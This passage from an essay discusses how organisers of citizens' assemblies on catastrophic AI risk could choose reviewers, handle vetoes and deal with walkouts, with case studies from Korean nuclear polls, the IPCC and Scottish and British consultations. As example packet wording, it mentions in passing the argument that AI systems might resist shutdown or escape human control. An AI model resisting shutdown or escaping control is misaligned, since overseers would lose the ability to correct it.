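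The objection is that whoever chooses the subject can safely invite criticism. *The urban right to AI* (2026) observes that organisations can take up the public input they like while keeping control of the agenda. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) similarly complains that public agencies have become good at recording what communities want without letting those wishes limit what the agencies do. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects to the companies' voluntary safety agreement with the White House because it lets them define the scope of their own oversight.

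A company's view of the debate can also affect the choice of subject. When Meta launched its first forum on generative AI, Clegg, then its president of global affairs, began *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) by mentioning "so much hyperbole" in the debate. He did not specify which claims were exaggerated, but an organiser working with Meta would still need some confidence to propose a session on human extinction.

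The pace of frontier AI easily meets Meta's published criteria for a forum topic, which should be significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. However, Meta's two guiding questions for the Industry-Wide Forum were based on the assumption that companies would keep building agents.

Companies can contribute without having this much influence. They could pay into a fund that somebody else manages, answer the drafters' factual questions and reply publicly to the results. The organiser and the advisory committee would choose the subject, and company staff would hold a minority of the seats. Companies might be less willing to pay on these terms, which would suggest that they had been paying for influence.

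### Who should appoint the reviewers

The organiser usually appoints the advisory committee. Fishkin (2018) wants the committee to represent different points of view and has it set the agenda as well as create the briefing materials, so the choice of members affects the deliberation from the start. An organiser can move quickly and look for people whom no organisation would nominate, such as scientists who doubt the danger but have never campaigned about it. But it can only look for views it knows about, and it may prefer people it already works with.

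When someone with a stake appoints the reviewers, the panel's balance can also swing sharply, even if each appointer thinks its own choices are reasonable. For the previous Korean electricity plan, five experts came from the nuclear sector and none from civic groups. After a change of administration, one came from the nuclear sector and six from civic groups.

Letting each camp choose its own reviewers would prevent some of this. The Korean Nuclear Society would have little reason to object to a nuclear expert it had picked itself, although it could still object to getting only one. A reviewer chosen by a camp can also confirm with some authority that the packet contains the case its members would make. However, someone still has to decide which camps exist and how many seats each receives. In the AI dispute, the companies could name a reviewer quickly, but the skeptical scientists have no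 organization to choose one for them. Camps may also pick their fiercest advocates, who may find it harder to agree on wording.

A neutral body, such as a national science academy or a parliamentary research service, could appoint the reviewers instead. This keeps the choice away from the sponsor and works well if all sides trust the body. For catastrophic AI risk, however, the body would have to decide which experts count, which is part of what the sides disagree about. An academy of computer scientists might appoint mostly computer scientists without questioning that choice, leaving out critics who study AI's effects on workers or tenants.

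Drawing reviewers by lot protects the organiser from accusations of picking friends, but the mix of reviewers depends on the pool. If the Korean ministry had drawn a committee of 12 at random from its 79 experts, the one nuclear expert would have had about a 15% chance of being chosen. The organiser can avoid this by sorting candidates into groups and drawing the same number from each. People will then argue about how to define the groups, but they will be arguing about published categories rather than individual people.

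For a packet on catastrophic AI risk, a mixture of selection methods would probably work best. The organiser could publish its list of disputes and groups and invite objections before appointing anyone. Groups represented by an organisation could each nominate several people, and the organiser could search published work for scientists who doubt the danger. It would then choose among the candidates in each group by public draw.

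Choosing the reviewers early matters because changing them later can be difficult, as the Korean ministry told critics of its choice of experts. A camp that thinks the selection is unfair may also refuse to take part. Even a fair selection may not achieve much if reviewers can only advise and cannot block a sentence.

### Conflicts of interest

Almost anyone who knows enough about AI to review a briefing packet has a stake in the subject. A company employee may own shares, a safety researcher's funding may depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, and a critic may have built a reputation on calling such fears a distraction. An organiser who excluded them all would be left with reviewers who had little idea whether the text was right. It is more practical to disclose these interests and choose reviewers whose interests don't all favour the same side.

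Participants might want to know about a reviewer's ties to the forum. The lab's announcements describe the Collective Intelligence Project as an adviser to the forum and then as one of the reviewers. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the group calls itself a partner and says it developed a round of its own public consultations in close cooperation with the forum. None of this is improper, and an adviser who knows the forum may review its materials better. But a participant who reads that outside organisations vetted the materials would probably assume those organisations were less involved with the forum.

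Personal connections are harder to interpret. Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, is a researcher at Anthropic, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*. Anthropic was not one of the six forum companies, but it belongs to the same consortium. Audrey Tang, who wants an assembly independent of all AI companies, is a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project. Someone who knew only one of these facts could misjudge whether the project leans toward or away from AI companies.

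A useful disclosure would name each reviewer and give their employer, main funders, financial stake in AI companies and any other role in the project. It should also include the reviewer's own view of the danger from AI, which can fit on one line, such as "Works for a software company; thinks an AI catastrophe this century is very unlikely." If the packet included these disclosures, participants could see whether a committee with balanced views on regulation leaned to one side on the risk of catastrophe.

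### Fringe views

The organiser also has to decide which views are too unusual to include on the review panel. Popularity among experts is an unreliable guide when people dispute who the experts are, and popularity among the public may reflect how little most people have heard about the subject. Asking the other reviewers is also risky, because each side has a reason to call its opponents fringe.

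In *Keep The Future Human*, the Future of Life Institute writes that an "influential fringe" advocates altering or replacing humanity. Even if only a few people would welcome a future run by machines, participants have good reason to know about that view if some of those people build the machines. They would have less reason to spend time on it if the people who held it had no influence over AI.

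The packet can include a view without giving anyone who holds it a seat on the committee. Seats are scarce, and each one gives its holder a say over the whole text, including parts they have no particular knowledge of. The drafters could instead report that some people would welcome machines replacing humanity, briefly explain why, and ask someone who holds the view to check the passage for accuracy.

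A seat among the reviewers makes more sense when a view would change many parts of the packet. Someone who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harm would object to the title, the order of topics and the list of proposals, and one attributed sentence would not answer those objections. Nor would one sentence be enough for someone who thinks the danger is too close for a chapter on the next thirty years to matter. Other reviewers may consider both people extreme, but both would find things to correct on nearly every page.

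## Who can block or change a sentence

Suppose the drafters of a packet on AI write, "Some researchers expect AI systems to escape human control within ten years." A sceptic on the advisory committee wants to cut the sentence, arguing that few researchers believe this. A reviewer who is worried about AI wants to change "some" to "many". The wording participants read depends on who makes the final decision, and people who publish disputed texts have settled that in at least five ways.

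| Who has the last word | Example | Text this tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser, after reviewers comment | America in One Room booklet on climate and energy, 2021 | Readable, but close to the organiser's own assumptions |
| Every reviewer, because all must sign off | NATO summit declarations | Short and vague on whatever divides the reviewers |
| Each side, over its own chapter | South Korean poll on the Shin-Kori reactors, 2017 | Forceful, with facts that contradict each other |
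| A chair, after consulting experts | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Coherent, but only as fair as the chair |
| Governments, line by line | The UN climate panel's summaries | Cautious, but hard for governments to disown |

### The usual practice in deliberative polls

When South Korea was planning its poll in 2017, James Fishkin advised the government to have an advisory group vet the briefing materials for balance and accuracy (*Why deliberative polling?*, Korea JoongAng Daily). He did not explain what should happen if the group disagreed. Fishkin's gene-editing criteria don't mention a vote, signature or veto either. Neither text gives reviewers the power to block a sentence or rules it out.

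In practice, the organiser seems to decide. The organisers of the 2021 climate poll printed a note that reviewing the materials did not mean endorsing them. They would hardly have needed it if every adviser had approved the text. The Maryland researchers revised their AI survey after experts commented on it, but they don't mention asking the experts to approve the final version.

Reviewers still have some influence under this arrangement, because an organiser who has promised a balanced committee will not want a member to resign publicly. But the threat of resigning helps famous reviewers most. A large AI company could probably get a sentence changed by threatening to leave, while a little-known academic with a better objection might not.

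An organiser who has the final say can keep the text clear and consistent and can reject bad suggestions, but the organiser's assumptions are also likely to stay in the text. The climate booklet gave one sentence to scientists who doubted the models, and a sceptic with the power to block the text would probably have demanded more.

### When everyone must sign off

Elliott's manual for practitioners comes close to requiring unanimous approval, because committee members must attest publicly that the packet is balanced and accurate. NATO is stricter and adopts a summit declaration only if no member objects. In 2008 the United States wanted to put Ukraine and Georgia on a formal path to membership, but Germany and France did not. All 26 members eventually accepted a declaration that the two countries "will become members of NATO", without a date or formal path. A committee divided over how soon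 AI might become dangerous could likewise reach agreement by leaving out the date.

Requiring unanimous approval can remove most contested sentences. Suppose 12 reviewers read a sentence, each has a 0.3 probability of objecting regardless of what the others do, and a single objection removes it. The sentence then survives with probability 0.7^12, or about 1.4%. If a packet had 20 such sentences, the drafters would lose all of them about three times in four. With only three reviewers, each sentence would survive about 34% of the time.

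However, reviewers from the same camp tend to object to the same things. If the 12 vote as two independent blocs, each with a 0.3 probability of objecting, the sentence is accepted 49% of the time. Adding ten more people to those blocs doesn't change that figure. But at least five groups in the AI dispute have a claim to be among the reviewers, and with five independent blocs the figure falls to 17%. An organiser who gives reviewers a veto should therefore consider the number of independent camps more than the number of people.

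By the same arithmetic, a veto favours bland wording. Suppose the drafters replace the contested sentence with a milder one that each reviewer has only a 2% chance of objecting to. With 12 independent reviewers, the milder sentence survives 78% of the time, 57 times as often as the original. With two blocs, it survives only about twice as often as the original.

In real committees, reviewers talk to each other, and drafters can rewrite a sentence instead of deleting it. The camps also won't be equally likely to object. If sceptics had a 90% chance of objecting to a sentence and worried reviewers a 10% chance, it would survive 9% of the time, however many people were in each bloc.

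The organiser could relax the rule by removing a sentence only if at least four of the 12 reviewers object. If reviewers decide independently, the contested sentence then stays in 49% of the time. But a camp with three seats could no longer block a sentence on its own, and small camps are the most likely to need a veto.

### The Shin-Kori sourcebook

In 2017 South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, stopped work on two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The country had already spent $1.4 billion on them, and after an outcry Moon promised to consult the public. The government appointed a nine-member committee to run a deliberative poll within three months. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that the company building the reactors expected the suspension to cost it about 100 billion won ($88 million). A long argument over wording would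 therefore have been expensive.

Participedia describes a 70-page sourcebook with four chapters. The committee wrote the first, on how the poll worked, and the second, on the science and history of nuclear power. Supporters and opponents of construction each wrote one of the other two, and the committee reversed the order of those two chapters in a random half of the copies to avoid favouring either side. The committee did not write a single text for others to vet, as Fishkin had recommended.

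The drafting went badly. *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (Joo, Lee and Park, 2019), a Hanyang University study of how to improve such committees, quotes at length from the organising committee's official white paper and from the report of a separate committee that verified the process. Each side was to draft its own chapter and check the other's. Experts would then verify the material, and the organising committee would inspect it for fairness and objectivity. But the two sides could not even agree on the table of contents. The organising committee proposed one and held three meetings about it and the drafts, but the sides still did not agree.

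The sides also disagreed about fact-checking. In early August, the Korean Nuclear Society's *공론화위원회 산하에 팩트체크위원회 구성해야* (2017) called for a fact-checking committee to examine both sides' claims, such as those about electricity prices and the cost of abandoning the reactors. The opponents, a coalition of civic groups, refused to let experts check the arguments in their chapter. The public deliberation committee then proposed checking only the data and sources that each side cited, and both sides accepted. It chose ten experts from candidates nominated by three scientific bodies.

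The opponents may have refused because they distrusted the likely fact-checkers, though Joo and colleagues don't explain the refusal. An environmental group had already complained that the learned societies asked to nominate members of the organising committee were conservative and friendly to industry. Two of those societies later also nominated fact-checkers.

Missed deadlines made matters worse. According to the pro-construction delegation's statement *시민행동 측은 국민을 대표하는 시민참여단에 대한 예의를 지키고* (2017), the two sides agreed on the principles for the sourcebook on 8 September. If they could not verify a claim together, the sourcebook would label it as one side's view. A week later, the opponents accused the committee of abandoning its principles and threatened to walk out. They stayed, but the 478 participants who came to the orientation on 16 September had no sourcebook.

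The verification committee reported that the opponents had submitted their text late and had changed it after reading the supporters' chapter. The organising committee had no legal means of stopping them. In *국민과 시민참여단의 알 권리를 보장하라* (2017), the pro-construction delegation complained that the opponents had rewritten nearly half their chapter, and compared this to retaking an exam after seeing the answers. But the delegation accepted the new version to keep the poll going. Participants received the sourcebook on 28 September and had about two weeks to read it, when the verification committee thought they should normally have had about four.

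### What the number-checkers could not settle

The nuclear society published a list of complaints on the day the sourcebook came out. According to its press release, *원칙과 공정성을 지키지 못한 시민참여단 숙의자료 유감* (2017), the two sides had agreed to print each other's objections as footnotes wherever they could not settle a point. The supporters raised 19 objections to the opponents' chapter. By the society's count, the opponents accepted two, allowed footnotes for five and left the other 12 passages unchanged. The society claims the supporters accepted or footnoted every objection they received.

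This is one side's account, but the passages show what a check of data and sources can miss. The opponents wrote that people living near the Kori reactors would need more than 22 hours to get at least 20 kilometres away after an accident. The society preferred an estimate of five and a half hours. The longer estimate was for 1.7 million people leaving by private car with no traffic control. The shorter one was for 158,000 people leaving a smaller area while officials controlled the main roads. Even if an expert confirmed that both figures matched their sources, participants would still not know which to believe.

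The two sides also disagreed about how much Japanese household electricity prices rose between 2010 and 2014. The opponents put the increase at 4% and the society at 25%. According to the society, the opponents had converted the prices into dollars, so exchange-rate changes hid most of the increase. Participants needed a footnote about the currency.

The society objected to some sentences for reasons other than accuracy. The opponents wrote that tests had found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the urine of a five-year-old living near the Wolsong plant. The society did not deny this, but it wanted the sentence removed because the dose was less than a thousandth of the legal limit and, in its view, the sentence only spread fear. Adding the dose would have been fairer than removing the sentence.

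The society also wanted to delete a passage from Svetlana Alexievich's *Voices from Chernobyl*, in which a father blames the disaster for the death of his seven-year-old daughter. The society called the book a novel and objected that nobody had proved the connection. Alexievich had compiled the book from interviews, so the opponents could reasonably present the passage as testimony. But many readers would take it as proof that radiation had killed the child, and checking figures could not prevent that.

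A dispute over one of the opponents' video lectures shows how a figure's meaning can change when it is retold. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) quoted the lecture as saying that the Fukushima accident had caused 1,368 deaths, and that nobody could establish how many people radiation had killed. *An unfair conclusion*, in the Korea JoongAng Daily, described the lecture as claiming that nuclear contamination had killed 1,368 people. The society and the newspaper both cited the Japanese government's objections to the figure, but they attributed different claims to the lecture.

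### What the Korean poll achieved

The verification committee concluded that the organisers should first have got the two sides to agree on the basic facts. Without that agreement, participants were vulnerable to whichever side communicated better. The arguments resumed at the final three-day meeting, where experts disputed cancer rates near nuclear plants and whether the country would have enough electricity without more reactors. The opponents later complained that some participants had asked to establish who was right before going on, and that the meeting had settled nothing. The complaint was reasonable, although the opponents had themselves refused a fuller check.

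Separate chapters also let each side decide what to leave out. A discussion moderator told Joo and colleagues that both sides kept withholding information that the other could use against them. Opponents can supply some of what is missing, but only if they know about it.

The poll still produced a clear result. Of the 471 people who completed it, 59.5% wanted to resume construction, and 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. The government followed both recommendations. About 90% of participants thought the process had been fair, although they may not have known how the sourcebook was produced. In a statement on the day of the result, the winning pro-construction delegation (2017) thanked participants but regretted the use of unverified data and the changing rules.

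An organiser could copy this design for AI, but it would be harder to use. The Korean question had two answers and two organised sides, whereas five groups writing about AI would produce five chapters, each with its own version of the facts. The Korean committee could also explain how reactors work in a background chapter without deciding whether to build the two in question, but a background chapter on losing control of AI would have to address the central dispute.

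Checking only the numbers would help even less, because a checker could confirm that a packet's percentages matched the Delphi study but couldn't tell whether the experts were right.

### A chair who decides

Giving one person the last word avoids contradictory chapters. According to its page on the *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, with an expert panel to advise him on the content. Governments and international organisations nominated the panel's members. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the report does not commit the panel to any policy.

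This keeps governments from blocking a sentence, but it leaves some doubt about who can. Bengio and colleagues write in the abstract that the independent experts, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion" over the content. If the Chair and most of the writers disagreed about a sentence, either could cite that description to claim the final decision.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), written for the United Nations, gives governments a similarly limited role in deciding its content. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel had full discretion over what to include.

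A chair can print a finding that a reviewer dislikes and describe a disagreement without softening either position. This works well if reviewers trust the chair. Bengio has publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a sceptic might reasonably want more than the right to send him comments. People who share Bengio's concern would be just as worried if a well-known sceptic were chair.

The chair of a briefing packet could let any reviewer add a signed objection of up to 50 words on the same page as a disputed sentence, so that a reviewer who loses the dispute can still record their dissent. Many appeal courts have a similar practice, in which the majority decides the case and a judge who disagrees can publish their reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe many disagreements among experts, but they don't mention a right to a signed objection when they describe the panel's role.

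Objections would need a limit, because a dozen reviewers with unlimited footnotes could add as much text as the briefing itself. They would also need to be easy to find, since a participant who reads only the summary will miss a dissent on page 40.

### Governments approving line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives governments much more power. Scientists write long reports and draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments then go through the summary line by line and try to agree on every sentence. The scientists are present and can resist changes that contradict the full report, which governments accept without line-by-line edits. If the delegates can't reach consensus, a government can ask the panel to record its differing view.

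At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe the human effect on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted strong wording, and the delegates rejected "appreciable" and other adjectives. They approved the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." Some scientists wanted stronger wording, but oil-exporting countries had accepted this sentence, so they could not easily dismiss it later as the view of a few environmentalists.

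More can be lost when governments see their own interests at stake. In 2014, delegates in Berlin discussed the summary's section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead work on the underlying chapter, complained in an open letter that the delegates agreed to the section only after deleting nearly three-quarters of its text. He suggested calling the result a summary by policymakers. The full chapter kept the deleted material, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

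Line-by-line approval can produce strong sentences. In 2021 the governments agreed that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet. The evidence had become much stronger in the 26 years since Madrid, and objecting to the word would have been embarrassing. Reviewers of a packet on catastrophic AI risk are closer to where the delegates were in 1995, or perhaps further behind, because they do not yet agree on what would count as evidence.

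An organiser who copied the climate panel would also need people like its scientists to keep reviewers from bargaining over what is true. The scientists know the full report and can tell a delegate that a change is wrong.

### Arguments for and against a veto

The best reason to give reviewers a veto is to protect those in the minority. If only one of six reviewers fears that humans will lose control of AI, the other five can outvote that reviewer on every sentence about the danger. A veto lets the sixth insist on more accurate wording.

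A veto can also increase participants' trust in the packet. They rarely have time to check it, and they have more reason to rely on a page that both a worried researcher and a sceptic have approved. Drafters also have a reason to consult both early, since either could block the text later. The Korean opponents had no formal veto, but the committee needed them to take part. After they complained that nobody was consulting them, it agreed to regular meetings with both sides.

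A veto is most useful to people who don't mind if the project fails. Suppose an AI company would rather the public did not vote on a pause. Its reviewer can keep raising objections until the printer's deadline, when the organiser must either give in or postpone the assembly. A reviewer who badly wants the assembly to happen can't convincingly threaten to delay it. Some obstructive reviewers will be sincere, which makes it hard to write a rule against obstruction.

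The other common objection is that vetoes produce vague text. When one side says the danger is urgent, vagueness often hurts that side more. Suppose a worried reviewer wants to print "AI could escape human control within five years", a sceptic wants "There is no good reason to expect this", and they settle on "AI may pose serious risks in the future". The compromise leaves out the sceptic's rebuttal, but it also leaves out the worried reviewer's reason to act now. Participants who read only the compromise could sensibly decide to wait, which is roughly what the sceptic would have advised.

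Leaving out the date helps those who want to wait, but vagueness about the probability of catastrophe may work differently. It tends to help whichever side participants already favour. Many Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and a vague page gives them little reason to reconsider. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million gains nothing from the phrase "serious risks", because readers may imagine a much higher number. A committee that removes both the date and the probability may believe it has been neutral when it has only made these effects harder to see.

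### Three kinds of veto

Organisers can avoid much of the argument about vetoes by distinguishing between kinds of sentence. A reviewer might want to block a factual statement, a change to their own side's case, or a claim in their opponents' case, and the reasons for allowing a veto are different for each.

Any reviewer should be able to demand a source for a factual statement and hold up the sentence until the drafters provide one. But a stakeholder should not be able to keep out a well-supported fact because it is inconvenient. Someone both sides accept should settle these disputes, ideally a person chosen before drafting begins. If the facts remain in dispute, the drafters can attribute each version and explain the difference, as they could have done with the two evacuation times near Kori. Checking assumptions takes longer than checking numbers, so the schedule has to allow for it.

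Each side should have a much stronger veto over its own case. If worried researchers say that a paragraph misrepresents their argument, the drafters should not attribute it to them, and sceptics should not be able to overrule them on what they believe. Each side's text should still have to be accurate and fit a length limit, and there should be a date after which neither side can rewrite its chapter in response to the other's. The Korean committee had deadlines but could not enforce them. It could have announced in advance that it would print the last version each side submitted on time.

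Reviewers should have no veto over their opponents' case, but they should be able to correct a false statement in it, ask for missing context and add a short reply. Participants came to hear both sides' arguments, and a veto would let a sceptic remove the argument that AI systems might resist shutdown, on the grounds that no system has yet done so on a dangerous scale. A worried reviewer could remove the argument that people would notice the danger in time, on the grounds that it might make participants complacent.

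The two Korean sides had similarly agreed to print each other's objections as footnotes. By the nuclear society's count, most of its objections never appeared, because its opponents could in effect decide which ones to allow. An organiser who uses this rule should not let the side whose chapter is under review decide which objections to print.

Reviewers who agree that a statement is true may still disagree about whether it belongs in the background or on one side's page, so somebody also has to decide where it goes. An organiser could let a chair decide and print signed objections, but the chair would then control the background, the part of the packet that participants are least likely to question.

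## When a side refuses to take part or the text is judged misleading

Reviewers with no power to block a sentence can still resign. Organisers usually defend a packet's balance by pointing out that people on opposing sides have checked it. If the worried researchers or the sceptics leave, organisers can no longer truthfully say this, even if the text hasn't changed. Withdrawal is therefore an informal veto over the claim to balance, but a group can use it only once and then has no say over what participants read.

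Some groups walk out because the drafters have misrepresented their case, and others because they expect to lose, so a walkout doesn't prove that a text is slanted. In South Korea, Britain and Scotland, groups left or boycotted deliberations on nuclear power and climate change, and each time the organisers went ahead without them.

### South Korea's review of spent nuclear fuel

In May 2019 the South Korean government scrapped its plan for managing spent nuclear fuel and set up a committee to consult the public on a new one. The industry ministry filled the committee's 15 seats with people it called neutral experts, following the example of the 2017 reactor poll. Opponents of nuclear power, who had taken part in 2017 and written their own chapter, refused to take part this time.

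The anti-nuclear groups complained that the ministry had shut out local communities and civil society in favour of "so-called neutral figures who know little about spent nuclear fuel", the journalist Moon reports in *Spent Nuclear Fuel Review Committee "Completion of Day 1 Nationwide Opinion Gathering"*. They had a point, since people who don't know a subject may not notice when a text on it is slanted.

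The committee's chair, Jeong Jeong-hwa, came to share some of their doubts. On 24 June 2020, six of the nine members at a meeting wanted to continue, but Jeong and two others did not. He resigned two days later, calling a deliberation without the anti-nuclear camp "a tilted playing field". Moon reported in *Increased Possibility of Delay in Wolsong MACSTOR Expansion Discussions* that Jeong wanted a new committee under the president or prime minister instead of the ministry. The ministry replied that the law put its minister in charge, and that it was self-contradictory to praise public deliberation, refuse to join in and then complain from outside.

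Both sides had reason to be suspicious. A temporary store at the Wolsong nuclear plant was due to fill up by March 2022, and extending it would take 19 months. Without the extension, three reactors might have had to stop. A long delay would have suited people who wanted those reactors closed, so the ministry could doubt the boycotters' motives. The boycotters could see that the ministry needed a favourable answer by August.

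The committee had a new chair by 1 July, although two more members resigned. On 10 July, 510 citizens began the national forum while anti-nuclear groups protested outside. The organisers said that speakers from civil society and the nuclear sector had taken part "in a balanced manner". In a separate deliberation on the Wolsong store, 81.4% of 145 local participants favoured the extension. The government approved the extension on 20 August.

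Asia Economy's *Review Committee* reports that an opposition lawmaker then accused the organisers of including 21 people with a stake in the matter among the participants, such as employees of the plant operator's suppliers. The committee said it had excluded everyone connected with the operator. Even if all 21 had voted for the extension, removing them would have left 78% in favour. Nobody can calculate how the other participants would have voted if the groups that stayed away had presented their case.

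The boycott also gave the organisers an excuse when critics complained that residents of Ulsan, a city near the plant, had no say. The new chair, Kim Soyoung, answered that the committee had written to civic groups there, but the groups had boycotted the whole process.

### Britain's consultation on new nuclear power

In February 2007 the High Court ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully in backing nuclear power, because its consultation had been "seriously flawed". The government consulted the public again, stating its preliminary view that companies should have the option of building new reactors. It hired a research firm, Opinion Leader, to run discussions with members of the public in nine places on 8 September.

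Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, WWF, the Green Alliance and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament pulled out the day before the nuclear consultation events. Electrical Review's *Green groups pull out of Brown’s nuclear consultation* (2007) reports that the environmental groups thought the information was unfair and neglected alternatives to nuclear power. The events went ahead. According to The Ecologist's *'Sham' consultation records 46 per cent in favour of nuclear power* (2007), 89% of participants were concerned about safety and 92% about new waste. Friends of the Earth said it had never been able to put its side of the case.

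Greenpeace took its complaint to the Market Research Society, the professional body whose code Opinion Leader had agreed to follow. The handouts told participants that nuclear power could make a "significant contribution" to long-term climate targets. Greenpeace (2007) wanted the handouts to say how significant, and cited an estimate by the government's own Sustainable Development Commission that replacing the country's existing reactors would cut emissions by only 4% from their 1990 level. It objected to the questionnaire, which presented the benefits as statements to agree with and the drawbacks as questions about how concerned or satisfied people were. It also objected that the designers had used green for nuclear power and renewables but blue for coal, oil and gas.

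The society's Market Research Standards Board concentrated on how the firm had prepared the text. Environmental groups, the nuclear industry, unions and others had reviewed the drafts twice. They received the first drafts three days before a workshop and later had five days to comment on a revision, but they never saw the final version. The ministry, which had already stated its view on new reactors, collected the last comments, decided how to answer them and prepared the final drafts. Opinion Leader approved the changes without having seen all the comments.

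The firm had also kept no record of who asked for each change and why, and it never reviewed the finished materials as a whole. In October 2008 the board ruled that the firm had broken the society's code by failing to take reasonable steps to avoid leading participants towards an answer. It found that some of the information was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced enough to create a "material risk" of leading them. The board did not specify which passages it meant or find that participants had actually been led, so the ruling doesn't confirm every objection Greenpeace made.

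The ruling came 13 months after the events, and the government stood by the decision it had made in the meantime. In Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*, officials pointed out that the board had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints and that the events were part of a much larger consultation. Opinion Leader's Viki Cooke responded that the society was "not competent to assess" deliberative methods, as Bain reported in *Agency chief talks regulation (or lack of it) for deliberative methods* (2008).

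The affair still left the government open to new legal challenges. A law firm advised it that these could delay the reactors by a year or more if the outcome of its consultation kept looking like a foregone conclusion (Daily Research News Online's *MR Case 'Could Spark More Challenges' to UK Nuclear Plans*, 2008). Someone who asked the government for papers about the Greenpeace complaint received only some of them and had to appeal to the information regulator, which ruled on the case in June 2010 (ICO's *Department of Energy and Climate Change*).

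### Extinction Rebellion and Scotland's Climate Assembly

The protest movement Extinction Rebellion had campaigned hard for a citizens' assembly on climate change in Scotland. When the Scottish Parliament required one by law, the movement's Scottish branch received two of the roughly 25 places on the Stewarding Group, which advised on the assembly's design. Both representatives resigned on 30 October 2020, eight days before the assembly's first meeting.

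They gave their reasons in Bella Caledonia's *If Citizens Assemblies are the way forward* (2020). They had joined after civil servants assured them that assembly members would decide for themselves how serious the crisis was and how to respond. But the secretariat, staffed by civil servants, had come to treat the government's target of net-zero emissions by 2045 as fixed. It had also rejected Julia Steinberger, a climate economist and author for the UN climate panel, whom they had proposed to lead the evidence on economics. They said it rejected her because she had voiced support for Extinction Rebellion. They feared that staying would look like approval.

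The organisers could defend the target because Parliament had asked the assembly to recommend measures for meeting it, and the government told The Herald that its climate advisers considered 2045 the limit of what Scotland could achieve. But the dispute was partly about the danger. Everyone involved accepted that the climate was changing, but they disagreed over how bad things were and whether assembly members should judge this for themselves.

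The Scottish Government's evaluation, *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, notes that the two left before anyone had decided on the content of the evidence. This doesn't fully answer their complaint about Steinberger, since evidence leads helped to choose that content. The evaluation also credits them with some influence before they left. Civil servants had proposed asking how Scotland should "respond to climate change". After a workshop that the two had suggested, the question became how Scotland should "change to tackle the climate emergency in an effective and fair way".

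The assembly went on to make 81 recommendations. In a survey of members after the seventh weekend, 75% agreed that the information had been fair and balanced. However, members were unlikely to notice the absence of an argument that nobody had presented. Some of the organisers later wondered whether the evidence had conveyed how severe the emergency was.

The activists were unimpressed by the outcome. In *Business as Usual is a Failure for our Climate Emergency*, Dyer, Kenrick and colleagues (2022) noted that the government had supported 69 of the recommendations at least in part or in principle. They took this as a sign that most of the recommendations did not challenge the government. But the official evaluators found that over a third of the recommendations included policies the government would not take forward, so members had evidently asked for some things it didn't want.

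### What helps a process survive a walkout

All three processes finished and governments received the results, but they did not persuade the groups that had left. Timing helps explain both outcomes. By the time of the British and Scottish walkouts, the organisers had recruited participants and fixed the dates, so they had strong reasons to continue and little time to revise anything. A group that leaves just before an event will get press coverage but can expect few changes to the text.

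A public dialogue is easier to stop before the public is involved. In 2010 two of the 13 people overseeing a British dialogue on genetically modified food resigned, and one of them called it a PR exercise for the industry. The organiser told Fruitnet that it was "business as usual", since 11 members remained. By September a minister had announced that the dialogue would not continue in its current form, according to FoodNavigator's *UK calls off public dialogue on GM* (2010). A new government had taken office in May, so the resignations may not have been the main reason.

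A process is also easier to defend if people the absent group trusts still make its case. In Scotland, the Stewarding Group included a Green Party politician and a board member of a climate coalition, so some of its members cared about climate change. But Extinction Rebellion wanted participants to hear economists who question growth, and these two advisers were no substitute for that. In Korea, the organisers said civil society was represented on the panels, yet the groups outside still demanded a halt. Organisers who choose a replacement can't assume that the absent group will accept that person as its spokesperson.

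Outsiders need to see enough of the drafts and comments to judge who was right. The Korean committee put its materials on its website after the government had made its decision. In Scotland the organisers published the evidence, but their archived page on the Stewarding Group lists minutes for only 12 meetings, although the last is numbered 17. In Britain nobody had kept a full record of the changes. A good record would help a group that left over a sound complaint, and would embarrass it if it had no good reason to leave.

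### What leaving would mean in the dispute about AI

If an AI company walks out of an assembly on whether to slow frontier AI, it avoids being associated with a possible vote for a pause and can later say that members were badly informed. But it also gives up the chance to argue for continuing. If it has unpublished safety tests that nobody else can describe, its absence may make the packet less accurate as well as less balanced, and it could then complain about the resulting mistakes. Any delay does the company little harm, because it can keep developing AI in the meantime.

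Delay is harmful to a group that wants to halt AI development, especially if the group thinks disaster may be only a few years away. Its best reason to leave is the one Extinction Rebellion gave. If the drafters list only ways to continue safely, a group that stays appears to accept that development should continue. But if it leaves, the drafters may give its place to someone who wants better testing, and participants may never read a proper argument for stopping. The group would probably have more influence if it threatened to leave while the drafters could still add a halt to the list of proposals.

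A sceptical scientist has less to bargain with but can still resign publicly. Lancaster University's *Resignation of Professor Brian Wynne from the Steering Group* (2010) reports that Wynne, who left the dialogue on genetically modified food, released a letter rejecting the organiser's claim to neutrality. A scientist who thinks an AI catastrophe is a fantasy may be glad to stop lending the idea respectability. But without a good sceptic on the committee, participants may read a strong case that the danger is real and a weak reply, and come away more worried. If the committee had only one informed sceptic, losing them could harm the text more than losing a famous company, and receive much less attention.

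### What the organiser can do

The organiser should first ask what would bring the group back. The organiser should grant some requests no matter who makes them, such as correcting a figure or adding a missing proposal, and refuse others, such as deleting an opponent's argument, even if the group walks out. If the organiser gives in to every threat, the groups most willing to leave will end up deciding what the packet says.

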